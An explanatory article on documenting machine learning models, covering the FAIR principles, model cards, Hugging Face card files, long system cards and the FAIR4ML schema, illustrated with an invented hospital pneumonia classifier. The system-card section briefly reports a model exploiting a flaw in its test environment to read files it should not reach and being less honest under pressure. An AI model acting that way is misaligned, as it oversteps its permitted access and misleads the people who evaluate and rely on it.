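# Model cards and FAIR metadata for machine learning models: what they record and what they leave out

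## Why trained models need documentation, and what FAIR asks of them

A machine learning model is software fitted to examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs come close to the answers in the training data. Researchers and companies publish such models so that others can use them without repeating the work, and two kinds of documentation have developed to describe them. A model card is written mainly for human readers and reports a model's uses, test results, data and limits. Metadata records some of the same information in fixed fields that software can search. For scientific models, the usual reference is the FAIR principles, guidelines from 2016 for making digital objects findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

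People share a model as a small set of files. The weights are the numbers that training produced, a configuration file describes the structure they fit into, and some code loads both and runs them. *Lifecycle for FAIR Machine Learning* (Castro, Psomopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an executable model as a file that accepts an input and produces an output, such as a prediction.

A skilled reader can recover a few things from the files alone. In *Making Neural Networks FAIR*, Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2019) catalogued 18,463 neural networks from 9,516 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. One common format for saved models, they note, holds the sequence of layers and the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A reader can often infer from the loss function whether a network sorts things into classes or predicts a quantity. Many repositories had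 no saved model, so the team also wrote a program to read the structure from the source code. When they checked its results against 1,343 saved files, the two matched with only 54% accuracy, possibly because some developers had since edited their code. Other facts are even harder to recover, because nobody can tell from a model's weights whose data went in, what the developers wanted the model for, or how often it is wrong.

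Take an invented case. Hospital A has a classifier that reads a chest X-ray and returns a score for pneumonia. Its staff took a public image model that somebody else had trained and fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on new data, here the hospital's own X-rays. Hospital A publishes the files. Hospital B, in another city, considers using them. Before it does, B has to find out:

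- whose X-rays A trained on, from which machines, and who decided which ones showed pneumonia
- what A meant the classifier for (ordering a radiologist's queue is a very different job from making a diagnosis)
- how often it was wrong, on which patients, and whether anybody has tested it outside Hospital A
- what size and format an image must have before it goes in, and what the score means when it comes out
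- which public model lies underneath, in which version, and whether both licences permit clinical use
- what software and hardware it needs

Most of these require a judgement. For example, a radiologist at B reads how A labelled its images and decides whether the practice is close enough to B's own. Prose suits this well because it has room for reasons and caveats.

Documentation's other purpose is to help B find A's classifier among all the models on the web and compare it with its rivals, which B has to do first. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, the paper that introduced FAIR, argue that humans read context well but cannot work at the scale and speed of modern research data, so they leave the searching to programs. Programs, however, handle prose badly. Many sciences use reporting checklists, and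 Musen, O'Connor and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling community standards for metadata as templates makes data FAIR*, point out that a person can tick a box to show that an article mentions something on a topic, but a computer cannot verify that the author followed the checklist. Even structured descriptions do not help much if every site structures them differently, and Zapilko, Castro and colleagues (2025) found that metadata practices on Hugging Face (the largest public site for sharing models), GitHub and Zenodo still differ in schema, vocabulary and precision.

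### Metadata, schemas and identifiers

Musen and colleagues use the usual short definition of metadata, "data about the data". The definition also applies to any other digital object. In the invented example of Hospital A, the classifier's author, date and licence are its metadata.

A vocabulary is a published set of terms with definitions, so that two institutions that both write "licence" mean the same thing. The best known for web pages is schema.org. A metadata schema lists the properties a record can have and the type of value each one takes, such as a date, a number, or a term from an agreed list. In practice the meanings of the two words overlap, and schema.org is mostly a vocabulary despite its name.

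JSON-LD is a format for writing the filled-in form. Ordinary JSON is plain text made of names and values. Nearly every programming language can read it, but it doesn't define what a name such as "license" refers to. JSON-LD links each name to a published definition. If Hospital A writes "license" and another hospital writes "rights", and both names point to the same definition, software can treat them as one field. A value can also be the identifier of another object, so Hospital A's record can link to the record of the public image model its own model is built on. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a working cloud platform for scientific AI whose catalogue accepts a model only with a valid metadata file. The platform then converts the file to JSON-LD, and can also convert it to MLDCAT-AP format, a European Commission profile for model catalogues.

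Such links work only as long as the identifiers in them do, and a web address can break when a hospital redesigns its site. A persistent identifier, such as the DOI (digital object identifier) that journals give to articles, keeps working because a registry stores the object's current address, which the publisher updates when the object moves. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of Dataverse, a data repository program, where a DOI leads to a page with the metadata, files, terms and version. The metadata stays public even after the owner restricts or removes the data.

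### The principles, applied to one model

FAIR began at a workshop in Leiden in 2014. It differed from similar efforts in aiming for "machine-actionable" description. Wilkinson and colleagues use the term to mean that a program should be able to identify an unfamiliar object's type, whether it is useful for the task, whether the licence and other conditions allow its use, and what to do next. For Hospital B, a search program would find chest X-ray classifiers, exclude those whose licence forbids clinical use, and fetch the rest.

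The four words break down into fifteen sub-principles. The table groups a few of them and translates each for the invented classifier.

| Sub-principle | What Hospital A (invented) would have to do |
|---|---|
| F1: globally unique, persistent identifiers | Register a DOI for the classifier and its metadata |
| F2: rich metadata | Describe the task, the type of image, the training data and the results |
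| F3: metadata that contain the object's identifier | Write the DOI inside the record, so that copies of the record still lead back to the classifier |
| F4: an entry in a searchable resource | Deposit it in a catalogue, not only on the hospital's own website |
| A1, A1.1, A1.2: retrieval through a standard, open and free protocol, with a login where necessary | Offer it over the ordinary web protocol; A may still ask users to register or sign an agreement |
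| A2: metadata that outlast the object | Keep the record online if A withdraws the classifier |
| I1: a formal, shared language | Write the record in JSON-LD instead of a PDF |
| I2: vocabularies that are themselves FAIR | Take general terms from schema.org and disease names from a published medical terminology |
| I3: qualified references | Link to the public image model and state the relation, "fine-tuned from", instead of a bare link |
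| R1: many accurate and relevant attributes | Give enough detail for B to judge whether the classifier suits its patients |
| R1.1: a clear licence | Name the licence and check that it is compatible with the base model's |
| R1.2: detailed provenance | Record who trained the classifier, when, on what, and from which base model |
| R1.3: the field's own standards | Use the formats and reporting rules that radiology already has |

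"Accessible" data can have restricted access. For sensitive data, Wilkinson and colleagues count rich public metadata plus clear access rules as a high degree of FAIRness, even if the data stay closed. Hospital A could therefore require an application for access to the weights, for instance because it worries that they reveal something about its patients, and still do well on FAIRness.

The rows also differ in who has to do the work. Musen and colleagues point out that repositories normally handle identifiers, search and protocols, so A can meet most of the findability and accessibility principles simply by choosing a decent repository. A is still responsible for the content of the metadata, where the principles are vaguest. They don't define how much metadata is "rich" or which attributes are "relevant". The 2016 paper leaves this open on purpose, since its principles are not a standard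 and anyone may adopt them piecemeal. Musen and colleagues propose that each scientific community write its own machine-readable template, because no program can work out unaided whether metadata are rich enough. They also report that many researchers simply declare their data FAIR when the data often are not.

### Data, software or something else

Wilkinson and colleagues wanted the FAIR principles to cover algorithms, tools and workflows as well as data. But they wrote the principles with data in mind, and these turned out to fit the others only loosely.

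Research software got its own version of the FAIR principles before machine learning models did. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* (Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2022) explains that software runs, consists of many parts and keeps changing, while a dataset changes little once it is archived. Its version, with seventeen sub-principles, therefore adds separate identifiers for components and for versions, and requires references to the other software a program depends on. It also divides "reusable" into two requirements, that people can execute the software and that they can understand, modify or build on it.

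A trained model resembles both data and software. Its weights are a table of numbers, like data, but once loaded they take an input and return an output, like software. According to Bioschemas, a community that adapts schema.org for the life sciences, the balance varies by type of model. A predictor behaves like a program, while the groups that a clustering method finds are closer to a dataset. Psomopoulos (2024), in *FAIR for Machine Learning*, lists "Are they something else?" as a third possibility and asks whether a model and its training data should be distributed together. That question is awkward for Hospital A because its training data are patients' X-rays.

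Katz, Psomopoulos and Castro (2021), in *Working Towards Understanding the Role of FAIR for Machine Learning*, argued that FAIR can apply to models but not always directly, and called for a community to work out the adaptation. Such a community formed within the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that develops shared practices for research data. The Alliance accepted the FAIR for Machine Learning (FAIR4ML) Interest Group in September 2022, after about two years of preparation (Research Data Alliance, 2024). One of the group's two task forces addressed the model life cycle. The other set out to build a metadata schema on top of schema.org, and Castro, Garijo and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR4ML-schema*, released version 0.1.0 in October 2024.

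Scientists met at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in June 2022 and later published *FAIR for AI* (Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines a model as a computational graph (the structure) plus a set of parameters (the weights) that can be expressed as scientific software, and it adapts all four FAIR principles to models. A model is findable when a DOI leads to the model, its metadata, instructions for running it on a sample, and measures of how uncertain its predictions are. It is accessible when people or machines can download it or call it remotely through standard protocols. It is interoperable when it works with other models, data, software and hardware; *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application* (Ravi and colleagues, 2022) suggests packing the model into a container with the software it needs. Reusability is the most demanding principle,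 since others must be able to reproduce the model's expected behaviour, and the model must give reliable uncertainty estimates on data unlike those its developers used.

These definitions cover using a finished model, not repeating its training. Huerta and colleagues exclude retraining because even with the starting weights, settings and code, someone with different hardware may have to change the batch size (how many examples the computer processes at once) or the learning rate, and may end up with a different model. This limit is tolerable for Hospital B, which only wants to run A's classifier.

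The FAIR4ML group asked at its kick-off meeting whether the field should keep the existing principles for data and software or write new ones, and the question has no settled answer. In practice, people apply different principles to different parts of a project. Castro and colleagues' life cycle applies the data principles to the training set, the software principles to the code that prepares it, and a set for AI that is still being developed to the model. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (2026), which compares methods for spotting changes in satellite images, follows the same split for its own data, code and models. This split seems sensible, though it leaves the model with the least mature set of principles.

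### What experts agreed on in 2025

The broadest attempt to fill that gap by surveying people is a Delphi study, in which experts vote in rounds and see the earlier results before voting again. Osmenaj, Sharma and colleagues ran it for Skills4EOSC, a European project on open-science skills, with advice from the FAIR4ML group (*FAIR Principles Implementation in ML/AI*, 2025). They started with 20 candidate practices, sent 183 personal invitations and contacted 43 networks. In the first round, 67 experts from 15 countries, most of them European, rated each practice from 1 to 5, and 54 of them returned for the second. A practice entered the final list if at least 60% chose "strongly recommended".

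Six practices passed at once:

- rich metadata
- evaluation results in the metadata
- a description of input and output formats, including any preprocessing
- a documented and preferably common metadata format
- a clear licence
- instructions for deployment

Four more practices passed only in the second round: persistent identifiers, retrieval through a standard protocol, qualified references to related objects such as code libraries, and a report of ethical considerations. All four have numbers from the original list of 20, so apparently none of the six new practices based on participants' suggestions passed.

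The experts took two rounds to agree on a persistent identifier, the first sub-principle of 2016, but accepted test results and deployment instructions, which are not in the 2016 list, in the first round. They seem to have been thinking about what a user needs on the first day. However, no practice is specifically about naming the training data, which is near the top of Hospital B's list, though "rich metadata" or "related objects" might cover it.

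The survey collected opinions and did not test whether models with these ten features get reused more or better. Osmenaj and colleagues invited all 67 participants to a closing online meeting in January 2025, but only five came.

### FAIR does not mean good

The acronym can be confusing because "fair" in machine learning usually means unbiased. FAIR concerns how people describe and share an object, so a bad model can still comply. The Research Data Alliance's *RDA FAIR for Machine Learning (FAIR4ML) Case Statement*, the group's charter, includes an explanation of the difference in its list of planned guidance.

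*Making Machine Learning Datasets and Models FAIR for HPC* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2022) combined two existing FAIRness assessments into 47 yes-or-no points and applied them to material from a supercomputing project. The score rose from 9 points (19.1%) to 39 (83.0%) after work on common gaps such as identifiers, metadata, licence and provenance. The gain helps anyone trying to find and use the material, but it is not evidence that a model trained on it predicts any better.

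Suppose the invented Hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the classifier has learned to recognise the machine more than the pneumonia. Hospital A can still register the DOI, write the JSON-LD, name the licence and satisfy all fifteen sub-principles. R1 requires accurate attributes, but the hospital may not know about the shortcut, and everything in its record can be true. Huerta and colleagues' definition of "reusable" would be harder to meet, because this classifier would probably be confidently wrong at Hospital B, where portable machines may have a different role. But a weak model with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates would still meet that definition.

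*From FAIR to AI-FAIR* (Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds FAIR necessary but insufficient in ecology. The paper argues that information about formats and files can show that a dataset will load into a machine learning pipeline, but not that it is scientifically valid for the task. Judging validity requires knowing how the observations were made, including where the sensors were placed and how they were calibrated. The same holds for the X-rays. If A's provenance record lists the machines and which patients each one served, a radiologist at B has at least a chance of suspecting the problem before anyone runs the classifier.

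## The model card, section by section

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages that would accompany every released model and describe its purpose, its limits and its test results for different groups of people. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the proposal at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019.

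"Model Cards for Model Reporting" argues that people who wanted to use a model had no way to learn about its systematic errors beforehand, and that the errors came out later, when the people they affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, among other groups. Some industries already had practices worth copying. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets with each part's performance under different test conditions, and medicine has the TRIPOD statement, a guideline for reporting prediction models, which the paper describes as similar to a model card.

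The intended readers include engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to pursue remedies. In the invented case, one such individual could be a patient at Hospital B whose pneumonia the classifier missed.

### The nine sections

The table gives the question behind each section and, for the invented case, who would most need the answer.

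| Section | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, in which version, of what type and under what licence? | Everyone; B's software team also needs the version to look up known bugs |
| Intended use | What did the developers build it for, and what should nobody use it for? | The department that would adopt it |
| Factors | Which groups, instruments and conditions could change its performance, and which of them did the developers test? | Radiologists who know B's patients and machines |
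| Metrics | Which errors did the developers measure, at what threshold, and why those? | Clinicians weighing missed cases against false alarms |
| Evaluation data | What did the developers test it on, and why? | Anyone judging whether the results would hold at B |
| Training data | What did it learn from? | The same people, plus anyone who wants to fine-tune it further |
| Quantitative analyses | How well did it do, for each group and each combination of groups? | Clinicians, regulators, patients |
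| Ethical considerations | What risks did the developers consider, and what did they do about them? | B's ethics board, regulators, patients |
| Caveats and recommendations | What did the tests leave out? | Whoever plans B's own tests |

Most of the model details are routine, but they have uses that aren't obvious. The developer's name can point to a conflict of interest, and the date gives a rough idea of which techniques and data were available. Mitchell and colleagues left the licence out of the list in their first draft but added it for the published version, which helps Hospital B. Companies may withhold proprietary training techniques.

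Developers can define the intended use as broadly or as narrowly as they like. The paper's example is plant recognition, either worldwide or in the Pacific Northwest. The entry for out-of-scope uses is modeled on the warning labels on food and toys. Hospital A, for example, might write "not for X-rays of children".

In the factors section, developers first list everything that could plausibly affect performance, which the paper sorts into three categories: groups of people, instruments and environment. They then list the factors they tested and explain any difference between the two lists. Hospital A may not know that its classifier relies on the portable X-ray machine, but a careful author would still put the type of machine on the first list, and would then have to test it or admit that they hadn't. If A split its results by machine, it would find that the classifier caught nearly every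 pneumonia on portable images but raised many false alarms there, and that it missed many cases on images from the fixed machine.

The paper sets stricter standards for evaluation data than for training data. Evaluation data should include public datasets, so that others can repeat the test, and should cover difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace with a fairly uniform population, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second test set with children, the elderly and people from outside that workplace. Training data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, so they ask only for basic details, such as how the data divide among groups. Hospital A couldn't publish its patients' X-rays, but it could publish how many came from men and women of each age.

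Developers use the ethical considerations section to state whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about health or safety, what they did to reduce risks, who might be harmed, and which uses are especially fraught. If they cannot determine how likely or how serious a harm is, they should say that they considered it but don't know. The caveats section covers any remaining concerns, such as a group of patients missing from the test set.

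### Disaggregated evaluation

The paper's main technical requirement is that developers break down the results in the quantitative analyses by the factors they have chosen, rather than publish only an average. This is called disaggregated evaluation. It has a precedent in medicine, where, according to the paper, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered in 1998 that clinical trial results be split by groups such as age, race and gender.

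A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of mistakes, and several error rates measure them. Suppose Hospital A tests its classifier on 2,000 patients, 400 with pneumonia and 1,600 without. The classifier correctly flags 360 of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 160 of those without it.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of sick patients that the classifier finds: 360 / 400 = 90%. The remaining 10% is the false negative rate.
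- **False positive rate** is the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags: 160 / 1,600 = 10%.
- **False discovery rate** is the share of its alarms that are wrong: 160 / 520 = 31%.
- **False omission rate** is the share of its all-clears that are wrong: 40 / 1,480 = 2.7%.

The same test yields an error rate of 3%, 10% or 31%, depending on the denominator, so an author could make a model look better by reporting only the lowest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four error rates and explaining which ones the developers gave priority. People have good reasons to disagree about which should take priority. In their example of a surveillance system, the operators mostly want few missed targets, whereas the people under surveillance mostly want few false matches.

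All four rates also depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more pneumonia but also flags more healthy patients. A digital card should ideally have a slider so readers can see the results at different thresholds.

Now take only the 400 patients with pneumonia, 100 in each of four groups. The table shows how many the classifier found.

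| | Under 60 | Over 60 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Women | 85 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Both sexes | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

*Unitary* results cover one factor at a time, such as men against women. Here they are all 90%, so a card with only these results would suggest that the classifier performed equally well for every group. *Intersectional* results combine two or more factors, and here they show a gap of ten points. That gap means the classifier misses three times as many older men as younger men, 15 in 100 compared with 5 in 100.

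The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, and the paper retells one of her examples, which follows a similar pattern. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all White, and the Black factory workers were all men.

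The choice of groups also decides whether a model counts as fair. One common definition, equality of opportunity, requires equal false negative rates across groups. A stricter one, equality of odds, requires equal false positive rates as well. Hospital A's classifier satisfies equality of opportunity when groups are defined by sex or age alone, but not when they are defined by both. A claim that a model meets equality of opportunity is therefore incomplete without a list of the groups compared.

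Reporting results by group takes a lot of data. Mitchell and colleagues want confidence intervals on the results because percentages from small groups are noisy. With 100 patients in each group, the ten-point gap between younger and older men has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, so it is probably real. If each group had only 20 patients and the classifier found 19 and 17 of them, the percentages would be the same, but the interval would run from about −8 to 28 points and the gap could easily be chance. Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by several factors at once. Two sexes, five age bands and three X-ray machines make thirty combinations, which leaves Hospital A with about 13 pneumonia patients in each.

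Very small groups also raise a privacy problem, since a reader might recognise individual patients. The paper mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, as a possible remedy. Someone also has to assign people to groups. For race and gender, the paper favours labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone's perception. It acknowledges that it is not always clear whether a dataset should include such labels.

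### The two example cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Developers at Google and the University of Toronto built it by fine-tuning a face recognition model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They meant it for light uses, such as drawing cartoon smiles, and for describing pictures to blind people. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what a face looked like.

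The card reports all four error rates by gender, by age and by the two combined, at a threshold where the overall rates lie between 4% and 14%. The false negative rate was higher for men as a whole, so the model missed many men who were smiling. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, which means that many of the older men whom the model classified as smiling were not. The results for men as a whole would not have revealed this second problem. Part of the effect may be that older men smile less in these pictures, because a false discovery rate rises when the trait being detected is rare. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests further training with images of older men.

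The card also discloses gaps in the testing. It lists race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but the tests cover only gender and age because those were the labels CelebA had. Skin type, which Buolamwini had found to affect the accuracy of commercial systems, was not tested. The test photographs also came from the same celebrity collection as the training photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would do on ordinary people's snapshots.

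The other card covers the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service from Google's unit Jigsaw that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. The card reports results on a synthetic test set, which consists of template sentences with different identity terms inserted. The test set is synthetic because real comments about some groups are disproportionately abusive, which makes it hard to tell whether a model reacts to the abuse or to the name of the group. The results are given as pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and pinned AUC calculates this for one group's comments mixed with a background sample from all groups.

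Version 1 had difficulty telling toxic comments from harmless ones when they contained certain terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Some users had already noticed this. The developers worked on the bias, and version 5 gave more equal results. The authors conclude that every new release needs an updated card, and that a card at launch might have revealed the problem earlier. I would not make the second claim any stronger, because template sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments, a limitation listed in the card's caveats.

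The training data were proprietary. The card mentions comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, labeled by crowd workers, but gives no breakdown by group. So one of the paper's own examples lacks the kind of basic detail the paper recommends when developers can't share the data.

### The card on Hugging Face

Most people who meet a model card today probably meet it on Hugging Face, where it has become a file format. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a page of the site's documentation, describes a text file named README.md that sits next to the weights. The main part is free text in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and tables. Above it, between two lines of dashes, is a block of metadata in YAML, a plain-text format for names and values. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the header of a French language model, camembert-base, as an example:

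```
---
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
---
```

The site reads this block so that users can filter models by licence, task or training dataset, and it links the model's page to the datasets if they are also on the site. Other fields name the base model and the newest version. The site uses the base model entry to infer whether the new model is a fine-tuned copy, a compressed version or a merge of several models. A search program at Hospital B can use these fields too, but the field names are the site's own, and the file does not link them to published definitions as JSON-LD would.

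Hospital A could fill in the licence, the task and the base model in a minute. The datasets field would be harder, because it takes the identifier of a dataset on Hugging Face, and A's X-rays are not there. A would have to describe them in the text below the header, which people can read but can't filter by.

The header can also hold test results. The documentation's example records a score of 64.59 for the language model Yi-34B on a reasoning test, along with the test's name, the metric and the leaderboard the score came from. Hospital A could enter its 90% sensitivity in the same way. The four group results would fit more naturally in a table in the text, so again a program could easily compare only the average.

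The text part follows Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, which differs somewhat from the original paper's nine sections. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of that paper, co-wrote the 2022 guidebook behind the template. Hugging Face launched the guidebook together with a tool for filling in cards without programming. The template merges ethics and caveats into one section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and adds sections for environmental impact, technical specifications and a snippet of code to get the model running. It also divides the work among three roles: a developer who trained the model, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, who can judge how the technology will affect people. One person can hold several roles, as would probably happen at a small hospital.

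Disaggregated evaluation, the original paper's main requirement, is only a recommendation in the template. The instructions recommend splitting results by task, domain and population subgroup, but note that developers most commonly use the section for aggregate benchmark scores.

Hugging Face also studied how people use the cards. The section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the parts readers look at first, and writers found it the hardest or longest to write. The site does not require a card at all, and many published cards contain little information.

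### System cards

By contrast, the companies that build the largest general-purpose models publish very long documents, usually called "system cards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are one language model with the same weights. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted users.

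That arrangement explains the word "system". Such a product's behavior depends on the weights and on the filters and standing instructions around them, so Anthropic tests several set-ups. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (± 14 points) without standing instructions. On the company's own website, with its default instructions, the figure was 94% (± 7 points). A card for the weights alone would not show this difference, which a developer who builds on the bare model needs to know about.

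Much of the rest covers topics that would not have belonged in a two-page card for a smile detector. Anthropic reports whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, and whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Almost fifty pages cover alignment, roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare.

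Other parts of the original format have shrunk or disappeared:

- **Training data.** The account of data and training takes less than a page. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, along with its web crawler and its filtering. It gives no proportions.
- **Intended use.** The contents list has no section on it. A short paragraph links to the company's usage policy, which sets out prohibited uses and the conditions for high-risk ones.
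- **Results by group.** Anthropic splits many results by topic and by product, but gives those of its main test for demographic bias only as overall scores.

The bias test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. One question mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. Without more context, the right answer is "unknown". When the context settled the answer, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time and had a bias score of −0.91%, where zero means that its errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. An overall score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because a lean towards stereotypes about age could cancel out a lean away from stereotypes about disability, much as the four groups of patients cancelled out at Hospital A.

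OpenAI divides its space in a similar way. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, while the assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. The table of contents of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has one entry for data and training and many for biology, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his many reviews of such documents, Mowshowitz (2026) found nothing meaningfully new in the training section of Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2.

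Some of this is reasonable. A general-purpose assistant has too many uses to list, unlike a pneumonia classifier, and the dangers that these documents discuss at length hardly existed for the models of 2018. The thin training section is harder to justify, because a larger and more varied training set raises more questions. The short form, which would suit Hospital A's classifier, is still in use among these companies. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for a single image classifier, which detects child sexual abuse material, alongside the system cards for its large models.

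### What depends on the author

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. They say the nine sections are not exhaustive and let card writers adapt them, so two cards may be hard to compare. They also noted that datasets suitable for disaggregated evaluation were not yet common, and they left the question of how different readers would interpret a card for future work.

The most serious reservation in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". The paper considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. It therefore presents the card as one tool among several, alongside third-party audits, "adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better ways for users to report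 problems.

The long system cards have not removed this dependence. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 tests itself. It published unflattering results, for instance that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. This is some evidence of good faith, but readers still have to trust the company's choice of which results to publish. Honest authors also make mistakes. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected three sections in which figures were labeled with the wrong configuration.

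Hospital A's card could mislead B even if every statement in it were true. The card might report 90% sensitivity overall, for each sex and for each age group, and its author might sincerely believe that these figures are enough. B would learn of the lower sensitivity for older men only if A reported results for sex and age combined, or if B tested the model on its own patients.

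## The FAIR4ML schema, property by property

FAIR4ML gives publishers of trained models the same fields to fill in, so that a program can search the records of many institutions together. A Research Data Alliance group develops the schema with NFDI4DataScience, a German research data consortium. NFDI4DataScience (2025) taught FAIR4ML and model cards as complements at a tutorial in Potsdam.

Version 0.0.1 of *FAIR4ML Metadata Schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024), a draft dated 4 June 2024, lists 47 properties for describing a model. Thirteen are new, 29 come from schema.org and five come from CodeMeta, a vocabulary for describing software. Version 0.1.0 followed in October 2024 and appears to be the newest release. The version matters most for test results, because draft 0.0.1 has no property for them.

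### Where a model fits in schema.org

Schema.org sorts everything it describes into classes, from general to specific. The most general class is `Thing`, and below it is `CreativeWork`, which covers books, photographs, datasets and computer programs, among others. People have long asked whether models are data or software. FAIR4ML treats them as neither by adding a new class, `MLModel`, directly under `CreativeWork`, alongside the classes for datasets and programs.

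`MLModel` inherits `author`, `license` and `version` from the classes above it, so they don't need to be defined again. The draft also borrows properties from sibling classes in schema.org. It takes `memoryRequirements` and `operatingSystem` from software, and `distribution`, the link to a downloadable file, from datasets. Castro and colleagues kept the original definition of `distribution`, which still begins "A downloadable form of this dataset".

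Because FAIR4ML reuses schema.org properties, a program that already reads schema.org can find the author and licence in a FAIR4ML record even if its programmers have never heard of FAIR4ML.

The table sorts the main properties of draft 0.0.1 by the question they answer.

| Question | New in FAIR4ML | Reused from schema.org or CodeMeta |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | `mlTask`, `modelCategory` | `name`, `description`, `identifier`, `version`, `keywords` |
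| Who made it, and who shared it? | `sharedBy` | `author`, `contributor`, `copyrightHolder`, `maintainer`, `funding` |
| Which model is it built on? | `fineTunedFrom` | |
| What data did the developers use? | `trainedOn`, `validatedOn`, `testedOn`, `evaluatedOn` | |
| What is it for? | `intendedUse` | |
| What are the risks? | `modelRisks`, `ethicalLegalSocial` | |
| How much did it emit? | `hasCO2eEmissions` | |
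| Who may use it, and how do they run it? | `usageInstructions` | `license`, `conditionsOfAccess`, `distribution`, `softwareRequirements`, `memoryRequirements`, `buildInstructions` |
| Where can people read more or report a bug? | | `readme`, `referencePublication`, `issueTracker` |

The new property `sharedBy` is for the person or organisation that put the model online, for instance by uploading it to Hugging Face. That person or organisation may have had no part in making the model.

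The four dataset properties follow the usual stages of development. Developers fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between settings, and then check the result on test data they have set aside. `evaluatedOn` is for any further dataset, such as a public benchmark or another institution's data. Clinicians could misread `validatedOn`, because in medicine external validation means a test at another hospital. Under this schema, such a test belongs in `evaluatedOn`.

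`modelCategory` is defined more loosely and covers the style of learning (such as supervised), the architecture (such as a convolutional network) and the algorithm (such as a random forest). One hospital could correctly label its model "supervised" while another correctly labels an identical model "CNN", and a search for either word would miss one of them. One contributor to the draft suggested splitting the property in two.

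The draft marks no property as mandatory, so a record that contained only a model's name would still conform to it.

### A record for the invented classifier

Hospital A, the invented hospital, could describe its pneumonia classifier like this:

```
{
  "@context": {
    "schema": "http://schema.org/",
    "fair4ml": "https://w3id.org/fair4ml#",
    "spdx": "https://spdx.org/licenses/",
    "ex": "https://example.org/"
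  },
  "@id": "ex:pneumonia-classifier",
  "@type": "fair4ml:MLModel",
  "schema:name": "Chest X-ray pneumonia classifier",
  "schema:version": "1.0",
  "schema:author": {"@id": "ex:hospital-a"},
  "schema:license": {"@id": "spdx:Apache-2.0"},
  "schema:keywords": ["chest X-ray", "pneumonia"],
  "fair4ml:mlTask": "binary classification",
  "fair4ml:fineTunedFrom": {"@id": "ex:public-image-model"},
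  "fair4ml:trainedOn": {"@id": "ex:xrays-training"},
  "fair4ml:testedOn": {"@id": "ex:xrays-test"},
  "fair4ml:intendedUse": "Ordering a radiologist's queue",
  "fair4ml:modelRisks": "Misses more pneumonia in men over 60 than in younger men"
}
```

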